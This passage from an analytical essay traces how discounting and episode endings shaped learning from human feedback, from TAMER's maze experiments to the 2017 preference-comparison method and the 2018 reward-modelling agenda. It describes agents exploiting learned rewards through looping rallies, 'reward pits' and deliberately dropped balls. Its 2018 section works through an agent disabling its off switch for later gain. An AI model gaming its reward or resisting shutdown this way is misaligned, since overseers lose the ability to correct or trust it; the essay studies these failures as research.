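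According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had consistently trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward. It is also good evidence for their diagnosis, because removing the end of the episode while keeping the long horizon eliminated most of the damage. However, the episodic and continuing groups took part at different times and may have differed in other ways. A later experiment added a pit to the maze and randomly assigned people to the episodic or continuing version. The continuing version was again far more successful with VI-TAMER at γ = 0.99 (p < 0.0001).

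### What the far-sighted robots had learned

If γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 work about equally well in a continuing task, a designer might as well choose the simpler one. Knox and Stone therefore looked for something that a far-sighted robot could do and a myopic one couldn't. They gave the robots that had learned the task two tests without a trainer.

In the first test, each robot started from ten squares off the shortest route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached the water from all ten squares within 100 steps, and robots with a lower γ generally did worse. But the robots might have visited these squares more often during training at some values of γ, so foresight may not explain the whole difference.

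The second test blocked the shortest route two squares before the water, so that the robot had to find another way round.

| γ | Trainers | Robots that learned the task | Robots that got past the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

No robot with γ below 0.9 succeeded. A myopic robot has only learned which moves its trainer liked, and those moves lead to the block, but a far-sighted robot can use its map to plan a new route if its reward model makes the water worth reaching. For Knox and Stone, this raised the "tantalizing prospect" that an agent could learn a far better policy than its trainer had in mind.

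Ten of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 still failed. A high γ lets a trainer communicate the goal but doesn't ensure that the trainer will. Many participants described rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones, which can produce a perfect route in training without indicating where the route leads. The robots also had a correct map of a very small maze, which made replanning much easier than it would be in most real tasks.

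### When the agent cannot plan perfectly

VI-TAMER can update every square because there are only 30. In larger tasks, learning algorithms usually concentrate on states near the agent's current one. To test whether γ = 0.99 would still succeed with updates limited in this way, Knox and Stone built a second version, aVI-TAMER, which simulates 40-step walks from the robot's current square and updates only the moves along them.

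In the continuing maze, this version took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and significantly fewer of its robots reached the water ten times (p = 0.0001). It made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this was the main cause, because even with four times as many updates, an exhaustive search would have gone less than one move deeper.

They again suspect that praise is the cause. All values start at 0, and praise quickly raises the values of the squares around the robot. Squares farther away stay at 0 until the robot imagines or visits them, so they look worse than the ones it already knows. The robot stays where its trainer has praised it, so the trainer never gets to praise it near the water. Maps of the learned values support this account, because distant squares were often still at 0.

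The standard remedy is to start with high values, so unexplored places look attractive. But the robot would spend a long time exploring against its trainer's wishes, and the trainer would probably think it wasn't learning. In 2013 Knox and Stone considered the remedy impractical for complex tasks. In a later article they were more hopeful about a mild version, such as starting from an estimate of the average reward, but they did not test it.

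Making the task continuing did not clearly improve this weaker planner's overall success, but it may have made learning more stable. Among robots that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 in the continuing version later went back to worse routes, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0923).

Knox and Stone found a similar result in Mountain Car when they reused the 19 frozen reward models and made the task continuing by putting the car back at the start each time it reached the top. The algorithm they used there also concentrates on nearby states. The continuing version did better than the episodic one at every γ from 0.3 upward, and at γ = 0.99 it took about 153 fewer steps per episode. But performance still fell steadily once γ rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. The best average, at γ = 0.7, was only about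 8 steps better than at γ = 0, a difference that could easily have been chance.

### A maze with a way to fail

The pit experiment tested whether these patterns would hold when an episode could also end badly, with the pit closer to the start than the water. In the original episodic maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, but with a pit nearby, that strategy teaches the robot to jump in, as in the corridor.

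All the robots had γ = 0.99, and Knox and Stone compared both planners in both versions of the task. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best. It beat VI-TAMER in the episodic version and aVI-TAMER in the continuing version on all three measures of success, though two of the differences from aVI-TAMER were not significant at the 0.05 level. Knox and Stone had also predicted that the pit would increase the advantage of the continuing version, but it did not for aVI-TAMER.

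In the episodic version, the weaker planner, aVI-TAMER, was more successful than the stronger one (p = 0.0365 for reaching the water ten times). This is probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits and so sometimes ended up at the water instead. As Knox and Stone put it, "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". A designer who tested only the weaker planner could conclude that the reward was safe, then see the robot's behaviour get worse after upgrading the planner.

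### From defending myopia to looking for a way out

In 2012, Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would be best for most common episodic tasks, with or without a goal. They already planned to try continuing tasks, and the results changed their advice. Their later article recommends that if a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience its task as continuing. They still preferred myopia for practical systems at the time, because the problem with local updates would return in any complex task.

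For research, they instead recommended long horizons. They expected agents with long horizons, probably in continuing tasks, to contribute most in the future, because only such agents could learn what a task was for. But they lacked an algorithm that could learn this way from human reward in a task too large to solve almost perfectly.

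## How the 2017 comparison method treats time

Knox and Stone had no way for far-sighted agents to learn from people in tasks too large to plan almost perfectly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained far-sighted agents on tasks of that size, Atari video games and simulated robots. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Nobody could press keys for that long, so people compared short recorded clips instead, and a reward model fitted to their choices supplied the reward at every step. In Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the agent's experience.

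Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour. A person chooses the better one, calls a tie, or skips the pair as impossible to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.

### From clips to reward for each step

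TAMER had to guess which recent action a key press referred to. A recorded clip removes the problem of reaction time, but each judgement now covers 25 steps in Atari and between 15 and 60 on the robots, and the fitting has to work out which of those steps earned it. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person's choice depends on the total predicted reward in each clip, S₁ and S₂:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

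The 2017 method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like Elo ratings in chess. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible.

The method sums the rewards in each clip without a discount factor. This matters little for 25-step clips, because even with γ = 0.99 the last step would count 79% as much as the first.

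A plain sum also gives the same total wherever in the clip the reward falls. If a position usually comes shortly before a point is scored, clips that contain it tend to win, and the model may learn to reward the position itself. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the method, *Learning from human preferences*, reports that the learned predictions anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, found hints of the same thing in Pong, where the model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the simulated judge counted only the game's own rewards. The reward model can therefore learn to anticipate rewards by a second or so even when the judge does not.

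### How long the long horizon was

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues optimized the predicted reward with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, using a discount factor of γ = 0.99. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, with γ = 0.995. The table shows both discount factors converted to clock time, next to two settings from Knox and Stone's maze.

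| Task | γ | Steps per second | Effective horizon | Weight of reward one second ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.99 | 15 | 100 steps, 6.7 s | 86% |
| Robots with 15 steps per clip | 0.995 | 10 | 200 steps, 20 s | 95% |
| Robots with 60 steps per clip | 0.995 | 40 | 200 steps, 5 s | 82% |
| Maze | 0.9 | 1.25 | 10 steps, 8 s | 88% |
| Maze | 0.99 | 1.25 | 100 steps, 80 s | 99% |

The Atari horizon is four times as long as the 1.7-second clips. If an agent earned the same reward at every step, 78% of the discounted total would come after the first 1.7 seconds. But a reward half a minute away keeps only about 1% of its weight, so the "long horizon" covers returning a ball or lining up a shot but is much too short for planning a whole game.

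The Atari agent's horizon of 100 steps lasted under seven seconds, slightly less than the maze robots' horizon at γ = 0.9. At that setting, the robots already failed more often in the episodic maze than they did at γ = 0. But the risk depends more on steps than on seconds, because an agent gets stuck in a positive circuit if it can repeat the circuit enough times before discounting makes the reward negligible.

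The figures for the robots are less certain. They rest on Christiano and colleagues' statement that a 1.5-second clip contains 15 to 60 steps. According to the documentation of Gymnasium, the successor to the software that supplied these tasks, a one-legged robot called Hopper acts every 0.008 seconds by default. At that rate, 200 steps last 1.6 seconds, not 5 to 20. The clips may have played more slowly than the simulation ran, or the 2017 tasks may have used different settings, so the 5 to 20 seconds are best read as time on the rater's screen.

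The agent also sees most of this horizon indirectly. A2C updates the policy from five steps at a time, a third of a second of play, and relies on the critic for everything later:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅)

Each r is a predicted reward, and V(s₅) is the critic's estimate of the value of the state reached after five steps. A consequence four seconds away affects the current action only once the critic's learned estimates reflect it. For the robots, setting λ = 0.97 shifts weight to the critic's estimates more gradually, over roughly 30 steps. Unlike VI-TAMER, these agents had to learn values from the states they visited. Knox and Stone had encountered problems in this harder case even with continuing tasks.

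### A constant that comparisons cannot fix

Suppose somebody adds a constant c to every reward that the model predicts. In a pair of clips with k steps each, both totals rise by kc, and the predicted choice becomes

exp(S₁ + kc) / (exp(S₁ + kc) + exp(S₂ + kc))

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of two k-step clips multiplies every term in the preference formula by exp(kc), which cancels. With c = 1 and 25-step clips, totals of 3 and 2 become 28 and 27, and the predicted chance of choosing the first clip stays at 73%. More comparisons between clips of equal length don't help determine c, because every value fits them equally well. Clips of unequal length would help, because c would then affect the prediction. If the second clip had only 20 steps, its total would rise to 22 instead of 27, and the predicted chance of choosing the first would be 99.8%.

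Whether c matters depends on how the agent's task ends. In a task that never ends, the constant adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the return. At γ = 0.99 that is 100c, from every state and under every policy, so the best option stays the best. If the episode ends after T more steps, the sum stops early and the constant adds

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The agent's behaviour can change the episode length T. At γ = 0.99 and c = 1, a policy that finishes in 10 steps gains 9.6, one that takes 100 steps gains 63.4, and one that never finishes gains 100. A positive constant therefore gives the agent an incentive to keep going, and a negative one gives it an incentive to stop. The distortion vanishes if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because the agent then cannot change T.

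*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) draws the general conclusion that comparing clips by their summed rewards cannot identify the reward in "variable-horizon" tasks, where runs of different lengths can start from the same state. Knox and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and earns exactly 0. A constant added to the predicted rewards would then not apply after the end, so comparing a clip that ran past the end with an ordinary clip would give information about the level of the rewards.

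### Zero-mean reward and episodes without endings

Comparisons do not determine the level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues set it by convention. They shifted the predicted rewards to an average of 0 and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 0.05 in Atari and 1 in the robot tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also made episode length independent of the agent's behavior. An Atari game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that the game had ended, so reward from the next game counted toward actions in the previous one. The paper also lists a standard setting in which losing a life ends an episode, but presumably that applied only to the agents trained on the real score. The robot tasks normally stop when the robot falls over or leaves a permitted range. Christiano and colleagues let them continue and replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent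 had to learn about through the comparisons.

Knox and Stone traced the failure of far-sighted agents to mostly positive reward combined with episodes that ended at the goal. The 2017 method had neither, which probably helps explain why its agents could use γ = 0.99 without learning to avoid finishing. This is an inference, since Christiano and colleagues don't discuss positive circuits and give a different reason for removing the episode endings.

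Removing the episode endings probably mattered more than setting the average reward to 0. When the average over recorded behaviour is 0, good behaviour still has a reward above 0, so a loop of good behaviour is still a positive circuit. In an episodic task, a far-sighted agent could still prefer that loop to reaching the goal. Without endings, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best.

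The zero average may have helped with learning instead. To help their weaker planner, Knox and Stone had considered, but had not tested, starting all values at an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting the average from the reward has much the same effect, because a starting value of 0 then stands for average behaviour. The match is only rough, since a neural-network critic doesn't start at exactly 0 in every state.

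The stated reason for removing the endings was that they give away information about the task. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, gives two examples. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward leads an algorithm to learn balancing. In Mountain Car, the episode ends when the car reaches the top, so any constant negative reward leads it to learn climbing. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, and an experimenter might then credit the human feedback for behavior that resulted from the ending. By default, the library does not allow the 2017 method to be trained on tasks with episodes of variable length.

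This leak and the positive circuit both come from the term c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). If the sign of c happens to suit the task, the agent appears to have learned from people, but if the sign is wrong, the agent avoids the goal. Christiano and colleagues fixed the length of episodes to remove the unearned success, and this also ruled out the failure caused by the wrong sign. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that poor results in variable-length tasks may partly explain why researchers so often fix episode length, and cites the 2017 paper as an example. That explanation is a conjecture about motives, and the 2017 paper mentions only the leak.

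### Endless rallies in Pong

Some agents still looped despite these changes, which suggests that the changes did not make a long horizon safe. In one ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

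That looks very much like a positive circuit, but it did not involve an episode ending. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which was trained only on early behaviour and captured only part of the true reward. If the model penalised losing a point but did not reward winning one, an endless rally would score as well as a win.

Small rewards for hitting the ball could make continuing the rally worth more than winning the point. Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 for each hit, and the agent hits the ball every 30 steps. At γ = 0.99, rallying forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99³⁰), or about 0.38. Winning the point now for a reward of p, with the next rally starting 60 steps later, is worth p + 0.99⁶⁰ × 0.38, or about p + 0.21. The agent therefore keeps rallying if p is below about 0.17. If winning the point ended the episode, it would keep rallying for any p below about 0.38.

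Removing episode endings makes loops less attractive but doesn't eliminate them, as Knox and Stone had found. The rallies are evidence that the 2017 changes did not make long horizons safe, though the changes may still have removed one cause of looping, the loss of all future reward at the goal.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a direct successor to the 2017 work, shows how the missing endings can harm learning. It kept the 25-step clips, γ = 0.99, the zero-mean reward and the absence of endings, but used a different learning algorithm and, in most experiments, added recordings of an expert's play. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface for air, which the agents never learned to do. The simulated judge applied a small penalty when a game ended, but an agent that stayed down gained extra time to shoot enemies, which more than offset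 the penalty. The comparisons also didn't convey how much more the game rewards bringing divers to the surface than shooting. With an ordinary ending, an agent that ran out of air would have lost all its later reward.

Pong and Breakout had a related problem when a person made the comparisons. The rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Earlier far-sighted agents would do almost anything to avoid the end of an episode, but these agents sometimes had too little reason to avoid it.

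Human judgement could also create loops in the 2018 experiments. The rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, hoping to encourage such exploration. This led to "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour and collecting reward without making further progress. Zero-mean reward and endless episodes did not prevent this.

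In both studies, fresh comparisons were the main defence against such exploits. In the 2018 experiments, new agents also trained from scratch on frozen reward models from successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents did much worse than those whose reward model had kept learning. Their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed, much as with Knox and Stone's frozen Mountain Car models. When people keep judging new clips, they can mark down an exploit once it becomes common. Persistent exploitation appeared in the 2018 experiments only when the reward model was frozen, although Seaquest and the reward pits show that fresh comparisons don't correct every misplaced incentive.

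### Results, and the choice of clip length

With these settings, the 2017 method worked well on the robots and unevenly in Atari. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On seven Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agents improved substantially in most games, and in some they matched or beat agents trained on the real score. In Q*bert, agents trained on human comparisons couldn't beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

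The method also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI, the agent meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. It could practise unsupervised for many hours for each hour of human judging, whereas TAMER's trainers had to be present for everything their agents learned from.

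Christiano and colleagues based clip length on how long raters took to judge the clips, and it had little to do with how far ahead the agent should look. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team tried to pick the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame.

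On the robots, they also tried clips of a single step. With 700 simulated comparisons, performance differed greatly from that with full clips, and they estimate that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to give the same results. A simulated judge reads true reward directly and is never confused by a lack of context, so the loss must come from how little one step can teach the reward model. (They didn't run this test in Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input.)

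The optimizer then adds up the model's predictions over spans much longer than a clip. The 2018 experiments compared predicted and true reward over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps (a little more than a minute of play). In Q*bert and Hero, models trained on human choices missed fine distinctions over 25 steps but closely tracked the true reward over 1,000, so small errors seem to have averaged out. In other games, the timing errors were systematic, and an agent could exploit them repeatedly.

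Single-step clips shorten what the judge sees, but they do not make an agent myopic, because the optimizer still sums the learned reward over an effective horizon of 200 steps. The 2017 paper reports six ablations, covering the choice of queries, the form of the feedback and the fitting of the reward model, and none of them varies the discount factor γ.

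## Was the return to a long horizon deliberate?

The experiments in the 2017 paper don't compare different values of γ, so the evidence about why the team chose a long horizon is in what its members wrote. Three accounts seem plausible. They may have known that earlier systems for learning from people ignored future rewards, and decided not to do the same. They may have copied γ from ordinary deep reinforcement learning along with the other settings, without treating it as a decision. Or they may have deliberately divided the work, with people judging what happens in a clip and the optimizer finding the actions that lead to it. More than one of these could be true, since a team can plan that division and still copy the value of γ.

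### Objections to the earlier systems

Christiano and colleagues discuss TAMER, COACH and Pilarski's prosthetic arm in their review of related work, but they don't mention discounting there. That would have been the obvious place to say they had rejected myopia, if they had. They write that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings where an agent can learn the desired policy fairly quickly. They object to COACH and the arm because the agent learns only in episodes where a person gives feedback, which looks infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of practice.

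These objections concern human time, and they apply to methods with different horizons. TAMER had γ = 0 and COACH needs no discount factor, while the arm's controller had γ = 0.99, the value that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari. The arm's controller also had a short horizon in clock time, but nothing in the review suggests that the team was comparing horizons.

A team that wanted to get the most out of a few hours of human judgement had a good, if indirect, reason to prefer a long horizon, although Christiano and colleagues don't make this argument. An agent can practise alone against a learned reward, but with γ = 0 it learns nothing from that practice about where its actions lead.

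The 2017 team also cites the 2013 paper in which Knox and Stone first trained far-sighted agents successfully, but only once, alongside Knox's doctoral thesis, as a reference for TAMER. Knox and Stone write in the abstract that all previous approaches to learning from human reward had been myopic, and that making a task continuing resolves some of the problems with long horizons. Anyone on the 2017 team who read the abstract knew that the choice of horizon was unsettled.

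The Atari experiments match the setup that had worked in the maze, with γ = 0.99 and a task that never ends. This is the best evidence that the choice was deliberate, but it is weak. The algorithm's standard value was already 0.99, and the team removed the episode endings to stop them from leaking information about the task. Knox and Stone also warned, in the same abstract, that praise still caused problems in continuing tasks once the agent updated mostly nearby states. An Atari agent cannot update every state evenly, so a team following Knox and Stone's setup would probably have mentioned the warning.

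### Settings carried over from ordinary reinforcement learning

The evidence that the settings were copied is more direct. Christiano and colleagues write that they used settings "found to work well for traditional RL tasks". The only one they adjusted was TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably that keeps the agent exploring. For Atari, they list γ = 0.99 among the standard settings. They also scaled the predicted rewards so that they could keep the parameters they used with the real game score.

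"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says that once the reward model supplies the reward, what remains is a traditional reinforcement learning problem that any suitable algorithm can solve. On this view, the optimizer needs no adjustment for the fact that its reward came from people. Knox and Stone had argued the opposite, that the designer should fit the discount factor γ to the signals people naturally give.

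Still, the team did look for places where standard practice would clash with human feedback. They raised TRPO's entropy bonus and preferred policy-gradient algorithms because the reward model kept changing during training. They dropped a penalty for large torques (twisting forces in a robot's joints) because raters can't see torques in a video. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games. They left γ unchanged, either because they considered it and saw no clash or because they never considered it.

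A short horizon was also a poor fit for the team's definition of success. They wanted the agent to score nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, and giving the two agents different values of γ would have made that comparison harder to interpret. In many of the experiments, a simulated judge preferred whichever clip earned more of the true reward, so its choices didn't take into account any reward that came after the clip. If an enemy ship in Space Invaders explodes half a second after the agent fires, a reward model that copied the score exactly would reward the explosion, and an agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to shoot. A fitted model may assign some of the reward to the shot, but relying on that for a whole game would be risky. Experiments built around hidden game scores therefore needed a far-sighted optimizer, whatever the team thought about human trainers.

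Christiano and colleagues discuss discounting once in connection with human judgement, in a footnote to the formula that predicts which clip a person will choose. They write that one could read the formula's undiscounted sum as assuming that the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip. They add that it would be reasonable to discount explicitly or to infer the person's own discount function.

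The footnote shows that someone had thought about how people value time, at least over a second or two. But it describes the model of the rater, and the paper doesn't connect it to the optimizer. The value of 0.99 did not come from any theory of what people want. Deriving γ from the rater model, and assuming that the rater's indifference extends beyond the clip, would have given γ = 1.

### What the raters had to judge

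The instructions to raters are the best evidence in the 2017 paper for a planned division of labour. Contractors had to pick the clip in which "better things happen". The instructions for the robot tasks also include the sentence "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and the Atari instructions contain nearly the same one.

The detailed instructions also suggest that raters were meant to judge the clip itself rather than what might follow it. Atari raters first played the game for five minutes so they could tell what was going on. They then had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including how many lives it had left or which level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they could treat its performance as average, but a clip that showed it dying was "definitely bad". In one robot task, an arm had to stay close to a red dot. Raters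 had to rate an arm that was near for part of the clip and far for part of it below one that stayed at a medium distance throughout, regardless of which came first. A rater who was thinking ahead would care a good deal whether the arm finished near the dot or far from it.

Suppose that in one Space Invaders clip, the ship destroys an enemy but is in the path of a missile when the clip ends. In the other clip, nothing happens and the ship is safe. A rater who follows the instructions picks the first clip. Since the missile hits after the clip ends, the agent will learn to move away only if the optimizer counts the later loss against the earlier decision to stay put. These instructions would serve a myopic agent badly, because raters who follow them ignore later consequences, as the agent does.

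The instructions to raters may have had a more mundane purpose. The two clips in a pair generally start from different situations, which makes comparisons harder to interpret, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A rater might prefer a clip just because the agent started it in a better position. The rule about lives and levels addresses this problem by explicitly excluding the past, whereas only the general rule that raters judge what they witness excludes the future.

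The division was also looser in practice than in the general rule. In Breakout, the list of good behaviour includes hitting the ball with the paddle, which matters mainly because of what the ball does next. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the first priority was to stand upright, although the goal was to move to the right. Human feedback on Ant did significantly better than simulated feedback, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to the rule about standing. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm.

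In both cases the rater supplied some of the foresight, and the team was pleased. They describe this as reward shaping, meaning extra reward for steps on the way to a goal, and present it as a way human feedback might outperform the true reward. They seem to have wanted raters to report what happened, but also to have welcomed useful hints. If they had wanted all the foresight to come from the optimizer, they would have had to treat these results as contamination.

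### Preference learning before 2017

Christiano and colleagues built on work in preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person ranks behaviour instead of scoring it, rather than on TAMER and COACH. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and co-workers, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson and co-workers. Whether the 2017 method "dropped" myopia depends on whether earlier preference-based methods were myopic.

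Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of robots whose desired behaviour nobody could demonstrate or write down as a reward. In their method, the robot carries out a complete run and an expert ranks it against the best run so far. The system sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the share of time, u, that the robot spent in each cluster. It then learns a weight, w, for every cluster and scores the run as

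J = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

A run that spends 20% of its time in a cluster with weight 1 and 80% in a cluster with weight −0.5 scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. This is the average weight per step, so the last step counts as much as the first. The system searches directly for a policy whose runs have high scores.

The simulated experts in the tests were equally far-sighted. In Mountain Car, where a run could last 1,000 steps, the expert preferred the car that reached the top soonest. In a simulated cancer treatment, the expert judged the outcome only by the patient's tumour size and drug toxicity after 12 months, so the first month's dose mattered only through its effect on that outcome. APRIL needed about 15 rankings in each test to catch up with a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

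An expert who sees complete runs can also deal with a loop by ranking the looping run lower, an option that Knox and Stone's trainers didn't have.

Akrour and colleagues mention in a footnote that a discounted measure of time could replace the plain share, which they chose for simplicity. Sebag's 2013 talk on related work with the same co-authors, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, starts from the usual aim of choosing actions to maximize expected total reward over a time horizon. Nobody in this group seems to have thought that human judgement called for a shorter horizon.

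The second paper that the 2017 team names as a model, *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), still compares complete demonstrations but allows for mistakes by the person ranking them. It notes that long demonstrations make such mistakes more likely. The 2012 paper had already suggested learning preferences over fragments, since an expert may like or dislike a run because of one part of it.

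The short clips came from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They measured a policy by its total reward over an episode but showed the expert much shorter clips, usually 10 steps long. For a bicycle simulator they used 300 steps, which came to only a few seconds of riding. Both clips in a pair start from the same state. The expert picks the one closer to the intended behaviour, and the system infers the policy that best explains the expert's choices. It measures closeness by summing, over the steps in a clip, how far the states and actions differ from those the inferred policy would produce.

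This method never adds up reward, so it has no γ. It resembles TAMER more than APRIL because the foresight has to come from the judge. Someone who knows that a cyclist should steer briefly left before turning right will prefer a clip that shows the leftward steer, even if the right turn comes after the clip ends. In the experiments, a program with a hand-designed, nearly optimal policy stood in for the expert, so the foresight came from that policy.

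The 2017 paper also cites work by Fürnkranz and co-workers, who wanted to avoid putting arbitrary numbers on events such as a patient's death. In the version that Akrour and colleagues describe, the system tries each action in a state and then follows its current policy until the run ends. It ranks the actions by the results and learns to predict the ranking. The finished agent picks the top-ranked action, much as TAMER does, but the ranking reflects everything that happened up to the end of the run. Wilson and colleagues point out that this approach requires a known reward function and doesn't involve a person.

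| Method | What the judge compares | Where the foresight comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fürnkranz and co-workers | Actions, each followed to the end of a run | The complete runs |
| APRIL and *Programming by Feedback* | Complete runs | The complete runs |
| Wilson and colleagues | Two short clips from the same state | The judge's idea of good behaviour |
| Christiano and colleagues | Two short clips, generally from different states | The optimizer, with some help from raters |

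None of these predecessors optimized a person's reward signals with γ = 0, so Christiano and colleagues had no myopia to drop. The long horizon looks like a reversal only when compared with TAMER and similar systems, which belonged to a separate line of research. Within preference learning, the new step was combining Wilson's short clips with a learned reward and an ordinary optimizer.

Christiano and colleagues explain that short clips save human time. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour did, but used less than ten times as much human time. However, a person who watches only a second or two of a run doesn't see how it turns out, so the rest has to be accounted for in some other way. Wilson and colleagues relied on the judge to do this, while Christiano and colleagues relied on the optimizer.

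The 2017 scheme kept the form of Wilson's comparisons but changed their meaning, so that a clip wins by containing more reward rather than by resembling good behaviour. If the 2017 raters still judged clips by their resemblance to good behaviour, despite their instructions, the long horizon would risk counting future consequences twice.

### Myopic training reconsidered in 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly discusses myopic reinforcement learning as one of the alternatives to its own research programme, which is based on learning a reward model from a user's feedback and optimizing it with reinforcement learning. Leike, Martic and Legg, three of the 2017 paper's six authors, wrote it with three other researchers.

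They first explain why myopia is appealing for safety. A myopic agent has no incentive to carry out long-term plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. Many of the behaviours that worry them, such as preventing people from switching the agent off or escaping the limits on where it can act, might take several steps to benefit the agent. Suppose an agent loses 1 point now by disabling an off switch and gains an extra point at every later step. Disabling the switch is worth −1 + 99 = 98 with γ = 0.99 but only −1 with γ = 0, so the myopic agent leaves the switch alone.

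The costs they list arise because a myopic agent leaves more work to the user. The user has to work out which actions deserve credit for a later result (the credit assignment problem), which limits the agent's ingenuity and hence its performance. Myopia also leaves the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm, which is a safety problem in itself. An agent with γ = 0 won't plan toward a bad outcome, but it also won't steer away from one unless the user foresees it.

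Elsewhere in the paper, Leike and colleagues write that a benefit of reward modelling is that the user can leave credit assignment to the agent and judge only outcomes. Feedback about values or advantages requires the user to know roughly how to do the task well, and agents trained that way typically don't become much better than people. They want to preserve the chance of solutions like Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. A trainer who approved or disapproved of each move would presumably have taught a myopic agent not to play it.

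They are less consistent about what a myopic agent's trainer must know. They say that a user could teach an agent a backflip without being able to do one, because rewarding the movements that produce it is enough. This example agrees with the results of Deep TAMER, whose agent outperformed its trainers, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's general argument. They don't test how much myopia reduces performance, and they acknowledge that myopic learning might be enough for tasks where people can assign credit fairly easily.

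The 2018 paper states the division of labour explicitly and gives reasons for it. It is unclear whether Christiano and colleagues already had this division in mind in 2017. One of their aims was that people should be able to teach tasks they can recognize but not demonstrate, which is some evidence that they did, but TAMER met that aim too, with γ = 0. The 2017 paper described TAMER as a system that learned a reward function, whereas the 2018 paper described it as a myopic system that learned from "human value feedback". This change could mean that some of the researchers noticed the difference only after the first paper, or just that it was irrelevant there.

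The 2018 paper also suggests that using a standard optimizer was part of the aim. Leike and colleagues count it as an advantage that anybody can plug a better reinforcement learning agent into the system as the field advances. They also want safe training not to reduce performance, so that nobody has a reason to prefer unsafe agents. The 2017 paper ends with a similar hope that learning from human preferences will become no harder than learning from a programmed reward. Given these aims, it made sense to adopt the usual settings, which included a long horizon.

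The team therefore most likely meant to give a learned reward to an ordinary far-sighted optimizer and took the exact γ from standard practice. The least supported explanation is that they considered trainer-reward myopia and rejected it. Christiano, at least, probably knew of the alternative, since he had proposed in 2014 that agents choose each action by how highly an overseer would rate it.

Neither paper settles whether anyone on the 2017 team considered a lower γ for human feedback, or tried one and left the result out. The papers also don't show whether Knox and Stone's results influenced the decision to remove episode endings. The published reason is enough to explain that decision, but it doesn't rule out a second reason.

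## Whether comparisons express reward or advantage

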